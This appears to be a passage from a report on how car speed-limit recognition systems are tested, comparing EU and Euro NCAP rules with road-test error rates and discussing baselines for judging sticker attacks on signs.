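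The EU's tests don't include altered signs. The regulation requires test signs to have no significant damage, including vandalism, and excludes partly covered signs. The same conditions apply to the signs that count in the 400 km drive. The Commission knew that signs could be altered, because the recitals list vandalized and manipulated signs among the causes of ambiguous information. It responds that ISA is a "best-effort" system and that the driver always remains responsible. The regulation does require protection against simple tampering with the ISA system itself, but that requirement doesn't cover stickers on signs.

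Euro NCAP's speed assistance requirements don't include tests with altered signs or sign-like posters either. A car on a long drive on public roads may pass a few signs with stickers on them, but only by chance and without an unaltered sign for comparison. A good score is therefore evidence that the system is accurate in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether the system can resist an attack.

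In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has drafted its own consumer test. Its *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) sets requirements for the system's availability and settings when the car starts, the display of the speed limit, and warnings when the car exceeds it.

### How often cars misread ordinary signs

Cars also display wrong limits when nobody is attacking them. In 2026, the British research center Thatcham Research reported on more than three weeks of driving in three cars, covering about 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

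| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars displayed the correct speed limit for more than 90% of the distance, the EU's overall threshold, although Thatcham's drive wasn't an approval test. Thatcham also recorded whether each car displayed the correct new limit when the limit changed, and the MG was wrong at about one change in four. A brief error after a change counts as a complete failure on this second measure but barely lowers the score by distance. Per-frame success rates, like the distance score, don't show how many changes a car gets wrong.

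The MG was wrong in 25.7% of events but over only 8.7% of the distance, so many of its errors were probably late changes or mistakes it soon corrected. A brief error may not matter much in a car that only displays the limit, but if cruise control adopts the limit automatically, a few seconds can be enough for the car to start accelerating.

The size of the error also matters. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The testers also saw limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph, several times, so at least one of the cars evidently had no reliable check against impossible limits. Such a check would be simple to add and would stop some misclassification attacks, but not one that changed a 30 to a 50.

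A much shorter demonstration by Euro NCAP gave similar figures. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes a 35-mile drive with five models. The Volvo EX90 scored lowest overall, identifying 76% of speed limit changes correctly and displaying the right limit for 80% of the drive. The Kia EV3 scored highest, at 92%, and identified 87% of changes. Euro NCAP warned that these results don't represent the cars' real performance, so they are useful mainly as an example of how the new test works.

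These error rates affect how to judge an attack. Suppose a car has a 25.7% chance of displaying the wrong limit on each pass, independently of the others. Even without an attack, it would fail three passes in a row about 1.7% of the time. In a trial of 30 combinations with three runs each, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. At the BMW's error rate of 9.7%, it would be under 3%. A group that tried many patterns without controls could easily mistake an ordinary failure for a successful hiding attack.

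But the error rates from the road tests are probably too high to use as a baseline for a careful trial. They include errors from outdated map data, electronic signs and changes displayed late, none of which should affect a clean sign in good light. Wang and colleagues' test cars displayed the unaltered sign in all 15 control runs. At the MG's error rate, that would happen only about 1% of the time. An unaltered control sign is therefore the better baseline. The road tests measured only speed limits, so they give no error rate for stop signs.

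The baseline for appearing attacks is how often ordinary posters and stickers produce a false sign. Thatcham's and Euro NCAP's percentages don't give this rate, because both combine false signs with missed ones. A maker or test organization could separate the two by recording the camera view alongside the display. Euro NCAP's test cars already carry one camera filming the instrument cluster and another filming the road ahead.

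### What manuals and test scores can't reveal

Manuals describe what the driver should expect, but they don't give the confidence a reading needs before the software uses it, the weight the software gives to the map, or the rule for replacing one reading with another. Words such as "may" also let one description cover several designs and model years. Tesla tells owners that it continuously upgrades the car through software updates, so a description that is correct today may not apply to the same car next year.

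Testing bodies have some of this information. To get EU approval, manufacturers must describe to the testing body the basic design of the system that determines the speed limit, including its sensors and any map sources. That description would show whether a particular approved car uses a map, but it may not include the rule for resolving conflicts between sources.

Researchers could find that rule without an attack pattern. On a closed road that is in the car's map, they could put up ordinary speed limit signs, some well below the mapped limit and some well above it, and record what the car displays. If the car ignored a genuine 85 mph sign on a road mapped at 35 mph, a sticker that made the camera read 35 as 85 would fail there too.
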